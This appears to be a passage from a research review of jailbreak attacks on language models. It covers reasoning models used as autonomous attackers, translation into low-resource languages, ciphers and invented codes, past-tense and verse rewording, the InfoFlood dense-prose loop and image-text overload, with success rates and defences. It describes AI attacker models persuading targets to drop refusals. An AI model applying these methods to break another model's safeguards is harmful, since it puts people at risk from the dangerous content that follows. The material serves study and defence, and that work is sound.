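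The attacker models differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3's messages often revealed its plan to the target, and it sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped requesting more after a success, in some cases because of its own refusal training. Grok 3 Mini kept requesting more detail, which gave it the highest average harm score.

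The word "autonomous" in the title needs some qualification, because the attacker models mostly used persuasive strategies that people had suggested in the instructions. The models chose when to use each strategy and adapted it to the conversation. The attack didn't seem to work when the instructions were only a brief order to jailbreak the target.

The attacker models used flattery or rapport-building in about 85% of their messages, and an educational or research framing in 69%. About 44% of the messages used dense technical jargon, which overlaps with information overload. InfoFlood, an information-overload attack, also uses a model to revise its prompts after each failure.

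Hagendorff and colleagues tested one defence, adding a fixed reminder to every message the target received. The target was to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had asked for or escalated towards harmful content. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked using ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring reply. They did not measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt, and they gave DeepSeek-R1 no instructions for getting around it.

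### Do more capable models make better attackers?

Hagendorff and colleagues argue from their results that as models' reasoning improves, so does their ability to break the safety training of other models. Progress in AI could therefore weaken the safeguards of models already in use, an effect they call "alignment regression". Their experiment includes two controls relevant to this claim.

In one control, the 70 requests went straight to the targets. Even DeepSeek-V3, the most compliant, gave a top-scoring reply to only 4.3% of them. The targets therefore usually refused these requests in their plain form, and the conversations changed that. But each target gave only one reply to a direct request, compared with 40 in the main experiment, which used four conversations of ten turns. The control therefore can't show how much of the change came from persuasion rather than from the extra chances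 or from having a long conversation at all.

The other control replaced the reasoning attacker with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, and kept the same instructions. On ten randomly chosen requests, only four of 900 replies got the top score. The average harm score was 0.885, compared with 1.845 for DeepSeek-R1 in the main experiment. The comparison is useful because DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3. V3 also has weak safety training, so refusals are unlikely to explain its failure.

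The comparison between R1 and V3 covers only one pair of models, and R1's training changed more than its ability to reason. Reasoning seems to have helped DeepSeek's model, but Qwen3 235B, which is also a reasoning model, had an average score of 0.55, lower than V3's. The study also didn't hold willingness constant while varying capability. Some attacker models were more likely than others to refuse the task, reveal the plan or stop early.

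In the PAIR experiments, GPT-3.5 was the largest of three attacker models but had the lowest success rate on Vicuna, 69%, compared with 88% for Mixtral and 78% for a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Chao and colleagues suspected that safety training made GPT-3.5, too, less willing to write jailbreaks, and that the model was harder to keep to the required format.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed this confounder by fine-tuning 22 open models to stop refusing. They then used these models as attackers against 29 targets, in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attacks were PAIR, a related method called TAP, persuasive rewording, and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns. Each pair's result was the highest success rate any attack achieved on 50 requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

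They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Attacker models with higher scores succeeded more often, with a rank correlation above 0.84, and targets with higher scores were harder to jailbreak. These results support both halves of the argument, which leaves the question of whether attackers or targets gain more from higher capability.

To answer it, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap between an attacker with score a and a target with score t, both written as fractions:

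δ = log[a/(1 − a)] − log[t/(1 − t)]

They then fitted a curve for each target. If p is the attack success rate,

log[p/(1 − p)] = kδ + b

The median fit had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Putting some example scores into that formula gives these predictions:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

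When both models move from 60% to 80%, the prediction stays at 31%. On this account, better attackers mainly endanger older models, which stay the same while new attacker models appear. This is close to what Hagendorff and colleagues fear for earlier models, but it gives no reason to expect new models to be easier to jailbreak than their predecessors.

Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to targets from the Qwen2.5 family alone, and it closely matched the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that were not used in the fitting. Those models were more capable than every attacker in the study, so this check covers only weaker models attacking stronger ones. All the attackers were ordinary chat models. The results therefore show that an attacker doesn't need to be a reasoning model to succeed, but not whether reasoning gives it an advantage beyond its test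 score.

General capability is also only a rough predictor of how well a model resists jailbreaks, and how a developer trains the model to refuse can evidently matter more. Three Llama 2 models and Llama 3-8B resisted much better than their capability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this was due to over-refusal in Llama 2 and adversarial training in Llama 3. Later Llama models returned to the trend. Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar exception. Llama 3.1 70B is older and less capable than DeepSeek-V3, but it gave top-scoring replies to only 33% of requests, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

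An older study by Zeng and colleagues found the opposite in its early trials, where GPT-4 was easier to persuade than GPT-3.5. They proposed that a model which understands an argument better is also more open to it. But they compared only two models, both from one company, and the gap had closed by ten trials. The capability study tested many more pairs, so it is better evidence about the general trend, although it doesn't rule out that particular appeals work only on models able to follow them.

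An attacker model's success correlated most strongly with its scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, and less with its science and engineering scores. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that psychological insight helps. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure persuasion directly and capable models score well on almost everything.

Peng and colleagues describe attackers with only one billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. Such a model would score poorly on a general knowledge test, so the test would miss the danger. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but add that attackers trained against one target often transfer poorly to newer ones. They recommend that developers measure how well a model attacks others before releasing it, and retest their deployed models whenever a much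 stronger open model comes out.

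## Requests put into another language, code, tense or verse

An attacker model may change a request's tone, framing and argument all at once, which makes it hard to tell which change got the target to comply. Translating a request, encoding it, moving it into the past tense or turning it into verse is closer to a controlled experiment, because the form changes while the meaning stays roughly the same. If a model refuses the bread question in English but answers it in Zulu, its safety training probably didn't extend to Zulu, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation. In practice the experiments are not fully controlled, because the past tense turns a request into a question about history, which isn't quite the same request, and some researchers changed more than the form.

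### Languages with little training data

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) suspected that safety training done mostly in English would not carry over to languages with little data. They used Google Translate to put the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back. They labelled each reply by hand as compliance, refusal or unclear.

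GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. At least one of four low-resource languages worked for 79% of the requests, which is the study's best-known figure. The same measure was 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones, so having four tries doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

The labels also show a trade-off that affects every attack of this kind. The new form must be strange enough to escape safety training but familiar enough for the model to understand. The success rate is the product of two shares:

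success rate = (share of replies that are clear) × (share of clear replies that comply)

Worked out from the published counts, these are:

| Language | Clear replies | Compliance among clear replies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Hindi | 98% | 7% | 7% |
| Scots Gaelic | 88% | 49% | 43% |
| Zulu | 70% | 76% | 53% |
| Hmong | 33% | 86% | 29% |
| Guarani | 34% | 47% | 16% |

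GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests in Hmong, but two thirds of its replies were unclear. It often just identified the language or translated the request back into English. Attacks in Zulu succeeded most often because GPT-4 understood the language fairly well and rarely refused. An unclear reply is only a rough sign that the model failed to understand, since a bad machine translation could also cause one.

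Any reply that engaged with the request on topic counted as compliance, a lenient standard. When Souly and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues judged replies more strictly, translation rarely produced a useful answer. The 79% figure is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 stopped refusing than that it gave useful help.

According to *Minionese* (2026), models tested on MultiJail, an early benchmark, gave about three times as many unsafe replies in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

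Newer models from the leading developers seem to have closed most of this gap. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) collected 81,900 responses from 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The gap for low-resource languages was within 1% either way for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

Their main experiment compared English with Korean, which has far more training data than Zulu. They gave 14 models 1,235 adversarial prompts, most of which already contained a jailbreak, and had a panel of three models check each reply for specific harmful details. On a severity-weighted harm scale from 0 to 100, the replies in Korean scored about 10 points lower on average.

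Part of that drop occurred because the jailbreaks worked less well once translated. When Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak wording and left a plain request, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean than in English, but open models were less safe. The judges' decisions also matched human judgments less closely in Korean than in English.

Progress has been uneven. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of 12 Indic languages in which safety still weakened steadily as training data became scarcer.

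### Ciphers and invented codes

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea with ciphers instead of natural languages. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 199 requests in each of 11 areas of harm, in English and Chinese. Their prompts explained a cipher and included three sample exchanges in that cipher, with harmful answers. GPT-4 judged the decoded replies and agreed with human labels 96.3% of the time on crime-related requests.

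Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 gave an unsafe reply to the crime-related requests in plain English. When the requests were in ASCII, the standard that assigns a number to each letter, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe replies to 37.2% of them and GPT-4 to 68.3%.

GPT-4 gave more unsafe replies than GPT-3.5 in ASCII mainly because it could read the cipher. People checked 50 replies per cipher and found that GPT-3.5 gave a natural, relevant reply in ASCII 48% of the time, while GPT-4 always did. Dividing the unsafe rates by these figures suggests that about 78% of GPT-3.5's readable replies were unsafe, compared with 68% of GPT-4's. This estimate is rough because the samples differ, but it gives no sign that GPT-4 was less inclined to refuse requests it understood. GPT-3.5 couldn't hold a conversation in Morse code or a Caesar cipher. GPT-4 usually could, and it gave unsafe replies to 55.3% of the requests in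 Morse code and 73.4% of those in the Caesar cipher.

A model that can decode a cipher isn't necessarily unsafe. Claude 2 gave relevant replies in ASCII 96% of the time, and none were unsafe.

The harmful sample exchanges account for much of the effect. When Yuan and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, GPT-4's unsafe rate fell to 2.0% in ASCII, 25.6% in the Caesar cipher and 39.7% in Morse code. These rates are better estimates of what the encoding contributes. In another version, they kept the harmful samples and told GPT-4 that the conversation was in cipher, but left all the text in ordinary English. The unsafe rate was 70.9%, so the attack could work without any encoding.

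Yuan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could not learn a randomly invented alphabet, even from more than ten examples. A year later, in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) used the prompt to teach newer models a random code that replaced some letters with other letters or with numbers. They then sent the request in that code and decoded the reply. A developer can't list all such codes in advance, and an attacker can make a code easier or harder by changing how many letters it replaces.

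The researchers tested five models on 320 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. GPT-4o mini flagged the harmful replies, and people then removed false positives. The attack succeeded on 86.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 20 codes per request, and on 59.1% of requests to GPT-4o, using 40. On the same two models, eleven older encodings combined succeeded on 20.9% and 28.1% of requests respectively, and PAIR on 9.7% and 25%. Using a single code per request cut the attack's success rate by more than half on every model.

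### Why stronger models can be more exposed

Huang and colleagues tested codes of varying difficulty on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. With an easy code, the models understood the request and refused it. As the code got harder, refusals fell towards zero, but incoherent and unhelpful replies became more common until the models couldn't use the code at all. The attack worked best at moderate difficulty.

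A stronger model can give useful answers in codes that are too hard for a weaker one, so the attacker has more codes to choose from. Within the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the most capable model had the highest peak success rate. It also kept more of its general knowledge at that peak, as measured by MMLU, so its harmful answers would probably be better too. With Gemini models, the attack kept improving as the codes got easier, instead of peaking at a middling difficulty.

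Huang and colleagues attribute these results to computational overload rather than mismatched generalisation. They argue that a model translating to and from a code while working out an answer has less capacity left to detect harm. The steady fall in MMLU scores as the codes got harder is consistent with this. But the experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a harder code is both more demanding and less like the safety training data. It would be more informative to train a model to refuse harmful requests in a hard code, then test whether it still complied.

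How well a model decodes a request also affects how useful its answer is. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts of three newer Claude models answering hard science questions through jailbreaks, and found a correlation of 0.79 between successful decoding and correct answers. But this measures only the decoding half of the trade-off, since a model can decode a harmful request and still refuse it, as o1 did in OpenAI's example.

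*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that better safety training makes models more resistant, while greater capability can make them less so. Newer models generally resisted better than older ones from the same family. But smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones, often because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions.

### The past tense

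A change of tense requires no decoding, so even a weak model should understand it. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested whether models that refuse a request in the present tense also refuse it as a question about the past. To take a harmless example, "How do I bake a loaf of bread?" becomes "How did people bake bread?"

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each of 100 harmful requests 20 times, and a request counted as a success if any of the replies was unsafe. The researchers used several judges and repeated the test with the future tense:

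| Target model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 70B judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

The number of tries explains only part of the increase, since a single past-tense version worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The future tense is a useful control because it also rewords the request as a question. Almost all of the effect was specific to the past tense with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the future tense also produced much of it with GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about history as less harmful.

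Putting a request into the past tense may change more than its form, because questions about history are often more innocent. A general account of how people once did something may be on topic but not much use as instructions. The o1 models tended to give less specific answers of this kind, and the researchers doubted that all of them were real jailbreaks. In the successful cases, the summary of o1's reasoning often included a note that the request might be harmful, but the model answered because the question was about the past.

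The attack worked best on topics such as hacking and fraud. It did worse on harassment, disinformation and adult content, perhaps because those requests contain more obvious warning words. A filter in front of the o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

A follow-up, *PAST2HARM* (2026), applied the attack to image generators. Simply changing the tense succeeded on 71% of requests within eight attempts. But image generators can have weak refusals to begin with. SDXL, for example, produced the harmful image for 31% of requests without any rewriting. The result is therefore little evidence of whether chat models have learned to handle the past tense.

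### Verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that verse alone could weaken refusals in models from any developer. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian and sent each one once to 25 models. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Their harmless stand-in for these poems is a verse about a baker's oven that asks how to make a layered cake.

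The 62% has no prose baseline, and the researchers chose the poems by hand, so their larger experiment is more informative. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a standard safety benchmark, into verse, and compared the replies with those to the original prose. Three open models judged each reply by majority vote. The researchers checked the judges against 2,100 human labels and report strong agreement. Unsafe replies rose from 8.1% to 43.1% overall, but the increase varied enormously between developers:

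| Developer | Unsafe replies to prose | Unsafe replies to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the word "universal" in the title. Claude Haiku 4.5 even gave unsafe replies less often to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%).

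The absolute rates also depend on a broad definition of success, under which a reply could count as unsafe for engaging willingly with a harmful request even if it gave no instructions. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a probable lower bound because they judged conservatively, but acknowledge that model judges tend to overcount harmful replies. All three judges were also among the models tested. These problems affect the comparison between prose and verse less, because the same judges scored both.

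Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models resisted verse better, possibly because they failed to understand the metaphors. On the 20 poems, GPT-5 gave two unsafe replies, GPT-5 mini one and GPT-5 nano none, which is too few to show a trend. On the 1,200 prompts converted to verse, their rates of unsafe replies followed the same order, at 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5%. But Google's three models all had rates between 65% and 67%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the larger Claude Opus 4.1. The developer mattered much more than the size of the model. Understanding metaphor may involve the same trade-off as decoding a cipher, but the evidence is much weaker.

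In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), some of the same researchers argue that poetic prompts work because poetry is common in pretraining data but rare in safety training data, as mismatched generalisation would require. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) describes an experiment that removed poetic devices from poems to find which ones made the attack succeed. No single device was necessary or sufficient. The effect seemed to come from several irregularities of form combined, so a filter that looks for rhyme or metaphor would probably not be enough.

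The weakness extends beyond poetry. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate prompts in five styles from literature, philosophy and related fields, and tested 31 models from 11 developers. The original prompts got unsafe replies 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate, at 16.7%, compared with about 42% for OpenAI's models and more than 65% for those of several other developers.

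These rates are higher than those for verse, particularly for OpenAI. That doesn't mean the models got worse, because Galisai and colleagues also gave the model a task, such as interpreting or translating the text, whose answer would contain the harmful information. The task adds competing objectives to the change of style, so the experiment can't show how much the style alone contributed.

### Training on transformed requests

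The obvious repair is to add the new form to the safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on 50 different requests. They mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation to stop the model from refusing everything. To measure the cost, they counted refusals of 100 harmless requests on similar topics:

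| Share of refusals in the training data | Success of the past-tense attack | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The number of refusals was the same in every mix, so a 2% share meant about 19,300 ordinary conversations and a 30% share only about 900. The 2% mix was a good compromise, removing two thirds of the attack's successes while adding three refusals per hundred harmless requests. Stopping the attack completely raised refusals of harmless requests to at least 22%. More training data might improve this balance. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic rather than tense, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would refuse innocent questions about history, and that rate could be higher.

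This kind of training can generalise to new requests in the same form, but it may not protect against a different attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested R2D2, an open model trained to resist GCG suffixes, and the past-tense attack succeeded on 98% of requests.

Training on translations has also worked as a defense. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, translated 745 harmful questions into eight languages and back, and kept the 365 whose meaning survived in all of them. The researchers report that fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on data from this set reduced the attack success rate by 96.2% without harming the model's other abilities. Vicuna's refusals were weak to start with, so a large reduction was easier to achieve than it would be with a well-protected model.

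Fine-tuning on a new language can also weaken safety. *Minionese* cites a study in which training a model on entirely harmless text in a new low-resource language was enough to jailbreak it. A developer who adds a language to a model may therefore need to repeat the safety training.

Even current models still refuse some harmless requests as a side effect of guarding against harmful ones. Lee and colleagues paired every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. Solar Open, a Korean model, had a low harm score but refused about 19% of the harmless prompts. None of the 14 models had both a harm score below 15 and a wrongful refusal rate below 2%.

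Invented codes are harder to train against because there are so many. Huang and colleagues tested a second model as a guard, checking Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs and outputs for harm. Without the guard, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of requests with six codes per request. GPT-4o mini as the guard lowered that rate by 9 percentage points but blocked 12% of harmless requests. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked almost everything, including 96% of harmless requests.

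Wei and colleagues had called for safeguards as capable as the model they protect, and using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard itself met that condition. The guard blocked no harmless requests, but it lowered the attack success rate by only 10 points and tripled the cost. Equal capability was therefore not enough, at least for a general-purpose model with only a prompt telling it what to look for.

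## Information overload by dense input: InfoFlood and its image-and-text counterpart

Huang and colleagues thought their invented codes worked because decoding left the model less capacity to detect harm. Information overload attacks rest on the same idea but can use ordinary language. It is hard to establish whether these attacks overload the model, because a dense rewrite also makes a request look less like the requests the model was trained to refuse.

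### From cognitive load to jailbreaks

The idea comes from John Sweller's cognitive load theory in psychology, which holds that people can keep only a limited amount of information in working memory, and that learning and reasoning suffer when a task demands more. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Overload*, asked whether complicated prompts could undermine a language model's safety training in a similar way. They tested ten open models with at most 13 billion parameters and the version of GPT-3.5 then behind ChatGPT, mainly on the 520 AdvBench requests.

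They used three kinds of prompt. The first put the request into another language, sometimes after a harmless exchange in English. The second replaced the request's most sensitive words with milder ones. The third turned the request into a puzzle about a fictional person, in which the model had to reason backwards from an outcome to its possible causes. For the bread question, such a puzzle might describe a kitchen that smells of fresh bread and ask what the cook could have been doing.

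The puzzles had the largest effect. They raised the attack success rate from 0.0% to 88.3% on ChatGPT and from 0.2% to 43.5% on Llama 2-13B, though the rate on Llama 2-7B reached only 5.0%. These rates come from keyword matching, so the 88.3% is best read as the share of puzzles that ChatGPT didn't refuse. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider the quality of the replies. A puzzle also asks for something different from the original request, so a model can answer it at length without giving the instructions the attacker wanted.

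Two of their other experiments happen to test the overload explanation, and neither supports it. In one, the conversation switched languages halfway through. When a harmless English exchange came before a harmful question in another language, the attack worked better than asking the harmful question alone in that language. When the harmless question was in the other language and the harmful one in English, the models mostly refused. Both conversations mix two languages, so both should be demanding, but only the first puts the harmful question in a language where safety training is likely to be thinner.

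The other experiment compared ways of paraphrasing. A plain paraphrase did not generally raise the success rate, but replacing the sensitive words did, even though this doesn't necessarily make a request longer or more complicated. Xu and colleagues suggest that some models detect harmful requests mainly by surface features of the words.

They also tried two defences. Adding two examples of harmful requests with appropriate replies cut the puzzles' success rate from 88.3% to 42.6% on ChatGPT and from 43.5% to zero on Llama 2-13B. This suggests that the quantity of text was not the problem, since the examples made the prompt longer. A general instruction to watch for unsafe content was less reliable. It lowered ChatGPT's rate to 61.7% but raised Vicuna-7B's from 50.2% to 74.1%.

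(The similarly named method of Upadhayay (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, is a separate one that exploits long contexts.)

### How InfoFlood works

Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *InfoFlood*, applied the idea to a single block of dense English. They use "information overload" for the effect they believe they found, in which excessive linguistic complexity disrupts a model's safety mechanisms without any added prefix or suffix. Their attack is a loop:

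1. An attacker model rewrites the request in dense academic prose, with a minimum length of 180 words.
2. The target model replies, and a judge decides whether the attack worked.
3. After a failure, the attacker model diagnoses what went wrong.
4. It revises the prompt to fix that problem while keeping the original intent, and the loop starts again.

The question "How do I bake a loaf of bread?" has eight words. An InfoFlood version would be at least 22 times as long and might read like a passage from a food science journal about the preparation of leavened cereal products. The request no longer appears as a separate sentence. The attention dilution account of Zhou and colleagues therefore doesn't fit InfoFlood well, because the harmful part is spread through the whole text and can't be separated from the distracting material.

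The loop closely resembles PAIR, but it commits to one style of writing and makes the diagnosis a separate step.

### Results and baselines

On a subset of AdvBench, InfoFlood succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-4o, 100% to Llama 3.1 8B and 86% to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yadav and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and used requests from two other collections, JailbreakHub and JailbreakBench. They reran several published attacks for comparison, and InfoFlood beat them in every combination of model and collection except GPT-3.5 Turbo on JailbreakHub, where an older attack did better.

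GCG, one of the weaker baselines, succeeded on only 4% of requests to GPT-4o, consistent with its usual failure to transfer to later hosted models. Its 18% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B is more surprising, because Yadav and colleagues optimised the suffixes on that model, and a white-box attack should do best on its source model. Their rerun of GCG may have been weak. But GCG has also done badly in other tests on preference-trained open models, so the 18% is plausible, and it makes GCG an easy baseline to beat on this model.

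Comparing InfoFlood with a fixed suffix also mixes two differences, since InfoFlood's prompts are denser and are revised after each failure. A fairer comparison would use the same revision loop to write short, simple prompts for the same number of rounds. If those prompts also reached 96% on GPT-4o, density would add nothing to the success rate.

The models tested are also no longer recent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cautions that the models in the original papers on older attacks may have been more susceptible than newer ones, and this probably applies to InfoFlood. No independent group appears to have published a rerun of the InfoFlood tests on later models.

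### InfoFlood against defences

Yadav and colleagues tested three defences, using the attack's success rates on JailbreakBench as the baseline, and concluded that none was adequate. Two were screening services, OpenAI's Moderation API and the Perspective API. Perspective scores text for toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, so it was unlikely to catch the attack's formal academic prose.

The third defence was SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues had proposed in 2023. It makes several copies of the incoming prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether the replies look jailbroken, and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. If each of N altered copies still jailbreaks the model with probability α, independently of the others, the attack wins the vote with probability

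P = Σ (N choose k) · αᵏ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2

Suppose SmoothLLM takes a majority vote over five altered copies of a prompt. Changing a few characters can break the exact tokens a GCG suffix needs. If the suffix has a 30% chance of surviving in each copy, it wins the vote only 16% of the time. A reworded request is ordinary prose, which remains readable with a few typing errors. If it has a 90% chance of surviving in each copy, it wins 99% of the time. By this reasoning, SmoothLLM should do very little against InfoFlood.

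The defence cut InfoFlood's success rate by 28 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Yadav and colleagues give the fall for GPT-4o as 40 points, but the rates they report before and after the defence differ by 30. This is not enough to rely on, but the abstract's word "fail" is too harsh.

The direction of the change also counts slightly against the overload explanation. Random typing errors make a dense passage even harder to read, so one might expect them to weaken refusals further. This is weak evidence, because errors can also garble the request so badly that the model has nothing harmful to answer.

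### Overload or disguise?

Two explanations could account for InfoFlood's success. One is overload, where processing the dense text uses up some of the capacity the model would otherwise use to recognise the request as harmful or to refuse it. The other is disguise, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation. The model has enough capacity, but it treats the rewritten request as an academic question because the request doesn't resemble the harmful ones in the safety training.

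The best defense depends on which explanation is correct. If dense prose works by disguising the request, training the model to refuse requests written that way should help, as it did with requests in the past tense. If it works by overloading the model, that training would help less, and it might work better to have another model restate each long prompt in simple words before the main model answers.

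Yadav and colleagues found that success peaked with prompts of about 190 to 270 words and then fell. If more text meant more overload, success might be expected to keep rising, since 270 words is far below the 128,000 tokens that a model like GPT-4o accepts. The overload explanation could still hold if density matters more than length, or if the model eventually loses track of the request, as it does with a very hard cipher.

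The curve is inconclusive, partly because it includes no prompts under 180 words. The peak is close to that minimum, so a 60-word version might have worked just as well. The lengths also weren't assigned at random. If prompts grew as the attacker model revised them, the longest ones would be for requests that had already been refused several times, and they would fail more often regardless of length.

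InfoFlood's rewriting makes a request denser, but it also changes the request's tense and framing. Changing a request to the past tense was often enough by itself to jailbreak GPT-4o, so some of InfoFlood's 96% success rate on the same model probably comes from changes like this, which don't make a request harder to process.

The most direct evidence in *InfoFlood* comes from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole prompts so that those with similar content lie close together. The rewritten prompts lay near a set of safe queries and away from the original harmful ones. Disguise would produce this pattern, but overload wouldn't have to, since an overloaded model could represent a prompt as harmful and still fail to refuse. However, Yadav and colleagues don't give the source or length of the safe queries. If those were also long and formal, the closeness may reflect a shared style.

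An ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method at a time, would be much more informative. Yadav and colleagues did not test their rewriting rules separately. With the bread question as a stand-in, four versions would be enough to pull the explanations apart:

| Version of the request | If overload is right | If disguise is right |
|---|---|---|
| The plain question alone | Refusal | Refusal |
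| A dense academic passage about something else, then the plain question | Compliance | Refusal |
| A short, simple rewording with InfoFlood's changes of tense and framing | Refusal | Compliance |
| The full InfoFlood rewrite | Compliance | Compliance |

The second and third rows matter most. Real results would be less tidy, and the two effects could add up, but the comparison would still show the size of each. The dense passage would need the same length and reading difficulty in both rows where it appears, and every version would have to be given the same number of attempts.

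Xu and colleagues have already run parts of this experiment. In their language-switching test, which resembles the second row, a harmful question in plain English followed a demanding context, and the models mostly refused. Replacing sensitive words, which resembles the third row, often worked.

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language* (Ge, Kirtane and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an ablation of academic style. The researchers tried to get models to express harmful stereotypes by beginning prompts with a summary of research papers, slanted to make stereotypes look beneficial. GPT-4 scored the replies for bias from 0 to 4. GPT-4o's replies averaged 1.71 with the summary, compared with zero when the researchers asked directly or used role play.

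Ge and colleagues then changed one feature of the summary at a time. On GPT-4o, removing the papers' author names or publication venues lowered the bias scores, while simplifying the summary until a school pupil could follow it raised them slightly. The attack's effect therefore doesn't seem to come from difficulty. Ge and colleagues also interpret the results as showing that the appearance of authority helped and the dense style hindered the attack. On GPT-4o mini, none of the changes made much difference.

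This experiment measured biased replies to neutral sentences, and the instruction to be biased was stated openly next to the summary. InfoFlood instead hides a dangerous request in dense text, where difficult prose might help more. The result still counts against the general claim that academic language weakens safety training by being complicated.

Some evidence suggests that excess material confuses models. *JailNewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that ask for fake news, includes an attack called context overload. The attack had a relatively high success rate, but the articles it produced scored lower for harmfulness than those from other attacks. *JailNewsBench* suggests that the extra context confuses the model into writing the article but also makes the article less coherent. If so, overload is a real effect, but it somewhat lowers the quality of what the attacker gets, much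 like the jailbreak tax on ciphers.

The evidence favours disguise as the main reason InfoFlood works. This evidence is indirect, because most of it comes from other attacks and older models, but the experiment in the table would take few resources to run.

### Overloading models with images and text

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2026) make a stronger claim for overload in *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking*. A vision-language model converts images and text into tokens that it processes together. Earlier attacks on such models mostly hid the harmful request in unusual images. Zhang and colleagues say their method instead increases the amount and density of harmful content, so that the model has too much to process before it can refuse.

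Their basic attack, INFER, splits a request between the text message and words written in an image. To work out the request, the model has to follow the message to an instruction in the image, then follow that instruction to a further phrase. A harmless version might put "baking bread" in one part of the image and a general request for an explanation in another.

The stronger attack, INFER+, adds written rules about how to reply, some of which use familiar techniques such as role play. It also repeats the picture and its text many times at different sizes in a branching layout. A random search on an open model, called the surrogate, chooses the rules and layout. INFER+ then combines the basic prompt with the expanded one, so it has two chances at each request.

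The researchers tested five open and three commercial models on two collections of harmful requests with matching images, MM-SafetyBench and HADES. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the replies. These are the success rates on MM-SafetyBench, with the best of three rival attacks for each model:

| Target model | Best rival | INFER | INFER+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.2% | 44.2% | 74.5% |
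| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75.1% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
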